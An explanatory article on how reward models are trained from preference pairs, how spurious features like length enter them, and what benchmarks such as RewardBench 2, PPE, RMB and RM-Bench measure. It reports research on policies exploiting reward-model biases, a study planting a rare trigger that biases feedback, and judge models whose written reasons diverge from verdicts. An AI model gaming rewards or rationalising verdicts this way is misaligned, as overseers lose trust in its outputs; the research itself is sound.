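# Reward-model benchmarks and spurious features in preference data

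## Reward models, preference pairs and spurious features

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should reflect how much people would prefer that response. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better, so developers train reward models on many thousands of these comparisons. A trained reward model can then score responses that nobody has compared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude, developers use these scores to train the language model.

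If the answers people preferred also tended to be longer, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length. The same can happen with bullet points, a confident tone or flattery of the user. Researchers call such properties spurious features, and a good deal of work from 2025 and 2026 tries to find and remove them.

### Collecting preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose the prompt asks how many days February had in 1900. One response is ten words long, "It had 28, since 1900 was not a leap year." The other, at 150 words, describes Julius Caesar's calendar reform, explains that every fourth year gets an extra day, and concludes that the month had 29 days because 1900 is divisible by four. The short response is correct, because a century year is a leap year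 only when it is divisible by 400, and an annotator who knows that rule will mark it as chosen. An annotator who doesn't may well choose the long one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgments rather than ground truth, and an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

Annotators usually see two responses side by side and rate their preference on a scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that does not allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training, so the training data shows which response was preferred but not by how much. The label "chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

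Developers build some preference pairs without asking an annotator to compare the two responses. One method, which Lambert traces to the UltraFeedback dataset, starts from scores for individual responses and pairs the best one with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For a constraint such as starting every sentence with the letter g, a developer can prompt a model once with the constraint and once without, and mark the response that follows it as chosen. Such methods can introduce spurious cues. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from ByteDance, warns that when developers create rejected responses by inserting errors, the reward model tends to learn to distinguish edited text from original text.

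The effort put into labeling preference pairs varies a lot. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, three to five people judged each pair, drawn from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. *TaP* (2025) instead uses several language models to score each response for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, weighted equally. Human labels are noisy even within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the pairs concerned how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, where preferences may be unusually unstable. Still, if people are this undecided, a longer or neater response could easily tip the choice.

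### Fitting the scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and give it an output layer that yields a single number. They then assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

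Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of the loss

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose that partway through training the model gives the short answer about February, which the annotator chose, a score of 0.5 and the long one 1.5. The difference is −1, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(−1), about 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If further training moves the scores to 2.5 and 1.5, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability, so it drops from 0.73 to 0.27. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on what it learns next.

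*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and concludes that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. Adding ten to both scores in a pair would leave their difference unchanged. An answer about the calendar and a poem could both score 2.5 without being similar in quality. This is one reason benchmarks mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher.

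The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so even two equally good responses need a winner. The label also doesn't record why a response won. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model has to compensate by pooling patterns from many similar pairs, and in doing so it tends to pick up surface correlations with the label.

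### Using the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the two draws were the February answers, the half-trained reward model above would pick the wrong one. A developer can also score a large dataset and keep only the best examples for fine-tuning. *Reward Modeling* (mrrostam, 2025) lists both uses. Such filtering often compares scores across prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss only compares scores for responses to the same prompt.

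In reinforcement learning the scores change the language model's own weights. The model in training, called the policy, earns the reward model's score for each response and pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the objective as the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model π₀. The policy that maximises it is

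π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

When β is 0.5, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by e², about 7.4. Doubling every score raises that factor to e⁴, about 55, but leaves the ranking of responses and the pairwise accuracy unchanged. Two reward models can therefore agree on the order of every pair and still produce different policies.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the score gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss in terms of the policy alone:

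L = −ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

Training on the preference pairs then updates the policy directly, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The policy is also an implicit reward model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts with chosen and rejected responses, tests such implicit reward models alongside ordinary ones. This link to reward models also makes DPO a reasonable setting for studying spurious features. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of response features, the DPO loss is again a logistic regression, this time on the differences in those features between chosen and rejected responses.

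### Length as evidence and as distraction

A spurious feature is a property of a response that correlates with the preference label but does not make the response better. In a thought experiment by Moya and colleagues, changing the spurious feature while holding fixed everything that bears on quality should leave human preferences unchanged. Length is a spurious feature in the February pair because adding 140 words of calendar history would not make the short answer more correct, and shortening the long answer would not correct it.

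Length does carry some information about quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that longer responses get higher scores because they hold more material and so are more likely to contain what the annotator was looking for. For example, an explanation of leap years that includes the century rule is better than one that stops at "every four years", and the rule usually makes it longer too. A reward model that cannot reliably tell whether the rule is there can still get that pair right by favouring the longer text. If the question is how many days February 1900 had, the same preference counts against the correct answer whenever a wrong one is longer.

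The earlier example shows how this can stay hidden. Suppose the half-trained model adds 0.4 for a correct answer and 0.01 for every word. The short response gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the long one gets 1.5 for its words alone. Training could correct the order by lowering the weight on length, but it could also leave that weight unchanged and raise the weight on correctness to 2.4. The scores would then be 2.5 and 1.5, and the pair would count as correct, but a wrong answer of 300 words would score 3.0 and still beat the short response. Reliance on a feature is how much the score changes when that feature changes and quality stays fixed. In this example, the model's reliance on length is 0.01 per word both before and after the order is corrected.

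The boundary of "spurious" is less settled than the definition suggests. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true quality no longer depends on it once the prompt and all the other measured features are known. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features were measured. If "mentions the century rule" is not among them, length becomes relevant because it stands in for the missing feature. They acknowledge that their definition may class partly informative features such as length as relevant. The thought experiment has a different weakness, since real annotators may fail it. Moya and colleagues themselves mention annotators who prefer longer responses even when the content is equally good, and they call such a feature spurious because it should not determine what the policy does. This is a decision about what the data are for, so it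 cannot be made from the data's statistics.

### Four claims about one feature

The statement that reward models have a length bias can mean four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Object of study | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in a benchmark | The test pairs | A count of how often the chosen response has more of the feature |
| Correlation in training data | The pairs used to fit the reward model | The same count on those pairs |
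| Reliance | The reward model | Scores for counterfactual pairs: two versions of a response that differ in the feature and as little else as possible |
| Exploitation | The policy | A change in the policy's responses after training or selection on the scores |

One row of the table can hold without the next. For example, a correlation in a benchmark may not exist in the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran an automated search for simple text patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. In Focus, one of its six subsets, length and formatting are associated with the rejected response, whereas in training data the chosen response is more often the longer one. The search also didn't involve a reward model, so it cannot show that any model relies on these patterns.

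A model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data either. The clearest case comes from the same work's experiments on text classification. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio for contradiction was 10, meaning that the odds of that label were ten times as high with the cue as without it. To test for reliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a cue without changing the right label, had a second language model check the rewrites, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped. By this test, neither classifier relied on the cue. Of the ten cues tested,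 BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data.

A reward model's reliance on a feature can also come from the pretrained model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) discuss two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". They found the same split in the original language models, before any reward training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. A preference for "Love" or "Freedom" is not really a spurious feature in the way that length is, but a leaning towards length or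 a certain tone could enter by the same route, and an audit of the preference data would miss it.

A policy may fail to exploit a feature that its reward model relies on. If all the draws in best-of-N are about 150 words long, the reward model's weight on length barely affects which one is chosen. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the change in the policy depends on the model's capacity, the optimisation procedure and how the reward varies across responses. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) deliberately biased the feedback to favour unusual stylistic marks, such as short strings of emoji, whenever a document contained a rare trigger, and then trained policies on the resulting reward models. Reinforcement learning weakened the bias. With the trigger in 1% of the training data, a statistical test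 over many held-out examples identified 67% of the affected policies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A length bias may well carry over to the policy more strongly than a bias tied to a rare trigger, since every response has a length and a policy can always write more.

Correcting one bias can also change which others a policy exploits. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an unmodified reward model, the confidence the Llama model expressed in its answers did not change, but it rose when they added a length penalty.

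## What RewardBench 2 measures and what it predicts

The only sure way to find out how a reward model will shape a policy is to train a policy with it, which is slow and expensive, so developers first compare reward models on benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues released the first widely used one, RewardBench, in March 2024. Its 2,985 prompts fall into four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, and scores are based on pairwise accuracy. The leading models soon scored so close together near the top that the differences were little help in choosing between them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists five reward models with scores between 93.1 and 94.3, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives 95.0 for another, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B.

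*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had typed into a chatbot. The first RewardBench took many of its prompts from existing tests of language models, so a reward model's score could agree with later test results partly because the prompts were the same. The team checked the new benchmark for overlap with twenty common tests and found none.

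### The six subsets

In every subset except Ties, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and a reward model gets the point only if it scores the chosen response highest. The method for creating the responses varies a lot between subsets.

Focus (495 prompts) tests whether a response answers the question. A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten versions become the rejected responses. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. Its rejected responses, which could be accurate and well written, discuss post-war diplomacy, environmental damage and American public opinion instead. The team checked this method by hand but did not check every case it produced.

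In Factuality (475), some rejected responses contain mistakes that a model made unprompted, while others come from models told to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged accuracy separately, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of cases where they disagreed. Reward models found the unprompted mistakes harder to spot. This fits the warning in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* that inserted errors leave traces. The team still used both kinds because unprompted mistakes alone would have given too few cases.

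Safety (450) uses requests that a model should decline, at least in part, such as one for instructions to build a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response declines and the three rejected ones comply. Most recent models decline correctly, so the team had to get many of the rejected responses from weaker models or by jailbreaking. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score very well on this subset. The original RewardBench also had safety prompts that a model ought to answer, which such a reward model would get wrong.

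Several models answered each of the 183 Math questions five times, and the most common answer served as the reference. A small Llama model then compared each response with the reference. Because even strong models make mistakes in this comparison, the team also checked every case by hand.

Precise Instruction Following (160) adds a constraint to an ordinary question, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks which responses obey it. All four responses come from the same language model. Otherwise a reward model might have to choose between a poor answer that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that ignores it, with no obvious right choice. Using one model also keeps the writing style fairly constant, which removes one possible surface cue, but Ravuru and Srivastava found others in the benchmark with an automated search.

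Ties (102) consists of questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The score combines two tests, which check whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 2.2 and "brown" 1.0. It passes both tests, since the gap of 1.2 between "violet" and "brown" exceeds the spread of 0.8 from "red" to "violet". If "violet" scored 1.4, the model would fail the second test because the spread would be 1.6 and the gap only 0.4. Ordinary pairwise accuracy cannot detect this failure because the order would still be right.

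The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so a single Ties prompt carries almost five times the weight of a Focus prompt. The small subsets are also noisy. Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts, so at 40% accuracy its standard error is nearly four points, and a five-point gap between two models may be due to chance.

### Why scores fell by 20 points

Models that did well on the first RewardBench typically score about 20 points lower on the second. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, went from 94.3 to 75.3. One reason is that the first benchmark mostly has two responses per prompt, while the second mostly has four. Guessing therefore gets 25% right instead of 50%, and a good reward model has three chances to be wrong instead of one.

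The format cannot explain the whole drop, though. If the Skywork model still ranked the chosen response above any given rejected one 94.3% of the time, it would get one or more of the three comparisons wrong in at most 17.1% of cases (3 × 5.7%), so its accuracy would be at least 82.9%. It averages 74.0 on the five subsets with four responses, so the comparisons must be harder. Most of the difficulty is in Precise Instruction Following, where the model scores 37.5, and Math, where it scores 67.2. It scores 91.7 on Focus and 96.9 on Safety.

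Developers may also have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of their own, and these models' scores on the two benchmarks agree more closely than those of other developers' models. They take this difference as a sign of such tuning.

A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 can hide quite different strengths, which depend on its training data and starting model. In the paper's own experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Skywork preference data gave 92.3 on Focus and 62.5 on Factuality, whereas the Tulu data gave 76.2 and 75.4. Combining the two datasets gave the best average for every starting model it was tried on. On Math, the starting model mattered more. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct reached 71.6, ahead of one built on a Llama model ten times as large.

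Scores have risen since the 2025 results, in which a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, led with 77.2. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is among the highest published scores. The paper's own system, a language model that uses checklists, reference answers and checking programs before it judges, scores 82.9.

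Scores on Precise Instruction Following, the hardest subset, have also risen. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns written criteria for a language model to judge by, and reports 81.9 on this subset, against 64.1 for a Skywork reward model. On Safety, the method scores lower than the Skywork model, at 72.4 against 96.7. However, not all published averages are comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, which doesn't fit a format where the judge picks one of four responses, and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its method.

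### From benchmark score to results in use

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in two uses. For best-of-N, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven evaluations, in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of the selected responses correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87, and the Factuality subset predicted that quality best.

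RewardBench 2 used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of their 16 responses right. The reward model's choice among those responses then mattered less, and results on the different evaluations were no longer correlated. The correlation of 0.87 is strong evidence for this setting, but it may be lower for the language models that developers most want to improve.

The second use was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy's weights in small steps. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. The best-of-N and PPO columns below use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

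| Group | Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, strong | Tulu 8B RL | Skywork + Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork + Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| | Tulu 8B RL | Skywork + Tulu | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
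| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| On-policy, weak | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Off-policy, or trained on other prompts | Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
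| | Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

In the first group, benchmark scores range from about 50 to 68, but the PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between the two within this group is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. The benchmark identifies reward models that are bad enough to do damage, such as the one at 6.1, but differences in scores above about 50 don't help predict the PPO result.

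Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on-policy" if it started from the same line of models as the policy, whereas the term normally describes responses that the current policy wrote itself. The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores in the table and the worst PPO results of any group except the weak one. The top scorer, at 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while a reward model that was trained on flipped labels and scored 42.0 improved it by 2.3.

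Llama 8B Instruct is closely related to Tulu, since both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. The problem with the two Tulu reward models in the last group was instead their training data, which came only from Skywork and had different prompts from the PPO run. Their policies also fell short, but by less.

It is unclear why the starting model matters so much. One possible factor is that reward models score text from their own model family slightly higher. When Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, those built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked responses from their own family a little higher than the other reward models did. Another possible factor is the size of the gaps between scores, which affects reinforcement learning but not a count of correct rankings. The reinforcement learning experiment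 tests neither explanation. It also covers only one policy and one type of off-policy starting model, although the starting model's effect remained when the team repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model.

Other benchmarks would not have been a better guide to choosing a reward model. The three Llama-based reward models also beat all the on-policy ones on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a test that sets style against correctness. Malik and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and other benchmarks over the 17 models, but the three models with flipped labels account for much of the agreement. Without them, the lowest correlation, which is with a set of human votes, drops from 0.89 to about 0.46.

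The choice of reward model depends on its use. The Llama-based models were the best of the 17 at picking among Tulu's responses but among the worst at training Tulu. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, told VentureBeat for *Your AI models are failing in production* that users can rely on the benchmark to select a model for filtering data or for inference-time scaling, such as best-of-N. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own line. This is sensible, but it means that a team that can't train its own reward model gets little from the leaderboard. The PPO column also averages task scores without recording whether responses became longer or more flattering, so it can't show whether a policy exploited a spurious feature.

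### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. The second uses 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from a single language model, so the correct and incorrect responses are similar in style and the mistakes are ones the model actually made.

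One experiment tested which measurements predict results in use. Nine well-known reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring response became the chosen one and another, picked at random, became the rejected one. Each reward model's set of pairs was used to train a policy with DPO, and the nine policies went on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. The original Llama model was rated 1178, and four of the nine policies were rated slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

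Frick and colleagues report that pairwise accuracy on the human votes best predicted the final ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.95, and comparing many metrics on the same nine models biases the highest correlation upward. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's score in its weakest category of prompts predicted the ratings somewhat better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness during training.

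A reward model can rank language models well despite low accuracy on single pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on the votes, 56.6%, yet its ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the responses had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. Errors on single pairs can average out over thousands of comparisons. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena's paper on PPE, suggests using accuracy when the reward model is for training and rank correlation when it is for comparing language models.

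The human votes also tend to favor longer responses. One baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, evidently picks the longer response every time. It agrees with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the DPO experiment, but with only 6.1% of the votes where the shorter response won. On the prompts with checkable answers, it does slightly worse than guessing. Length therefore correlates with the votes but not with the correctness labels, and since the final ratings come from the same website as the votes, they may also be correlated with length. When Frick and colleagues used ratings adjusted for style, the human votes predicted them slightly less well than the unadjusted ratings, while the correctness tests predicted both equally well.

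One of the three reward models that the length baseline beat was Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which its developers had trained on data meant to reduce such biases. It still produced the fourth-best of the nine policies. This is only one case, but it shows that a reward model can lose accuracy in predicting human votes without producing a worse policy.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, found much weaker correlations with downstream performance. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO, and the two older personalised benchmarks it was compared with reached at most 0.14. All the reported values are odd multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked, so none of these figures is precise.

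### RMB

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) designed *RMB* to cover a broad range of uses. It divides about 3,200 real user prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and contains more than 18,000 preference pairs built from the responses of 14 language models. GPT-4 wrote criteria for each prompt and graded the responses on a five-point scale. In a sample of 200 pairs, its preferences matched human annotators' 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness. A high score on RMB therefore reflects agreement with GPT-4, including any bias it has toward length or formatting. The newer GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.738.

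RMB has a pairwise test and a best-of-N test, in which a reward model must rank one winner above at least two losers. Scores on the best-of-N test were 17.5% lower on average and more spread out. Zhou and colleagues also had reward models choose among five responses to prompts from other evaluations. The best-of-N test was generally better than the pairwise test at predicting how well the models chose, while the original RewardBench predicted this poorly. Zhou and colleagues did not try PPO, so they tested RMB's link to results in use only for best-of-N selection, where RewardBench 2 also predicts well.

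Among the ten best models on RMB, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so the overall order depends heavily on how many prompts of each type a benchmark includes. This may partly explain why benchmarks disagree about particular models. Starling-RM-34B led the original RewardBench at its launch and was the best conventional reward model on RMB. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Starling-RM-34B of 72.0 on RMB but only 45.5 on RewardBench 2. Its average across all the benchmarks in that paper, 61.9, is almost the same as that of Eurus-RM-7b, which scores nearly 13 points higher on RewardBench 2.

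## RM-Bench and other tests that set style against correctness

A reward model can score well on a benchmark partly because the better response is often longer or neater, and the overall score does not show how much this helped. To address this, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote every response in *RM-Bench* in three styles and tested every combination of styles.

### Three versions of every response

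RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four domains: Chat (129), Code (228), Math (529) and Safety (441). Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so a reward model cannot succeed just by favoring the stronger model's responses.

For Chat, RM-Bench used a long prompt full of corrupted sentences to make GPT-4o add a factual error to a good answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For Code and Math, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and RM-Bench kept one response that passed the automatic check and one that failed. One coding prompt asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The incorrect response uses Python's built-in rounding, which gives 14. In Safety, refusing is the correct response to harmful requests and the incorrect response to harmless ones that sound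 alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

GPT-4o's original responses are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that to get a short one. In Chat, the short, detailed plain-text and Markdown versions of the correct response average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (word fragments). Length differs far less in Code, where they average 503, 628 and 664 tokens, presumably because even a summary has to include the program.

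Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in total, the number that *EnGRICH* (2026) lists. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) spells out which of the nine belong to each of the benchmark's three splits:

| | Short incorrect | Detailed incorrect | Markdown incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short correct** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Detailed correct** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
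| **Markdown correct** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each split's score is the average of its three cells. The overall score weights the four domains equally, so a Chat prompt counts about four times as much as a Math prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and w points for each step up in style, from short to detailed to Markdown. With w = 0.6, the correct versions score 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2, and the incorrect ones score 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The model gets every Easy and Normal comparison right. On Hard, the correct short response beats the incorrect detailed one (1.0 against 0.6), and the correct detailed response beats the incorrect Markdown one (1.6 against 1.2). But the correct short response loses to the incorrect Markdown one (1.0 against 1.2), so the Hard score is two out of three. If w is above 1, a single step in style outweighs correctness and the Hard score falls to zero,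 while Easy and Normal stay perfect.

Style can affect a reward model's score much more than correctness does. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, one of the reward models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, gave 4.48 to a one-sentence statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the statement wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

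### Scores since 2024

In 2024 the team tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the Hard comparisons it got 28.4% in Math and 30.7% in Code. Thirteen of the 20 best models overall scored below 50% on Hard. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong responses still overlapped heavily in Math and Code.

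These results are out of date. The table includes newer scores from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and model cards from NVIDIA (2025) and FriendliAI. The models with "GenRM" in their names are reasoning reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Easy minus Hard |
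|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested 2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 40M version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 4.1 |
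| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | 91.2 | 85.7 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | 88.9 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | 94.0 | 90.5 | 77.4 | 87.3 | 16.6 |

The highest scores belong to ordinary reward models that output a single number and were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Their developers focused on the data, using people and language models to select 26 million preference pairs. But the data don't fully explain the scores. Two of the Skywork V2 models have about 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same preference pairs, yet the one that started from Llama scores 86.5 on Hard and the one that started from Qwen3 scores 70.1.

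Among the reasoning reward models, the one with "Principle" in its name has the smallest gap between Easy and Hard. Wang and colleagues trained it to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy or clarity, which may reduce any general bias toward long answers. The 235-billion-parameter model scores higher when the styles match (90.5 against 86.4) but lower on Hard.

Language models without reward training have also caught up with trained reward models. *Skill-RM*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.8 overall when prompted to act as a judge, against 73.1 for GPT-4o. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored only 82.2.

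A model's verdict may not follow from the assessment it writes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a model rewarded only for its final verdict can pick a winner by length or style and then write reasons to match. In their experiment, this kind of training raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of judgments on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. This supports the idea that the reasons can diverge from the verdict, but the experiment does not show that length or style is the cause.

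Progress also varies by domain. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing reasoning reward models with about 7 billion parameters each, which all scored between 51.8 and 58.2 on Code. Their own best model reached 91.3 on Math but only about 61 on Code. Larger models can do better on Code, where the 235-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scores 81.4.

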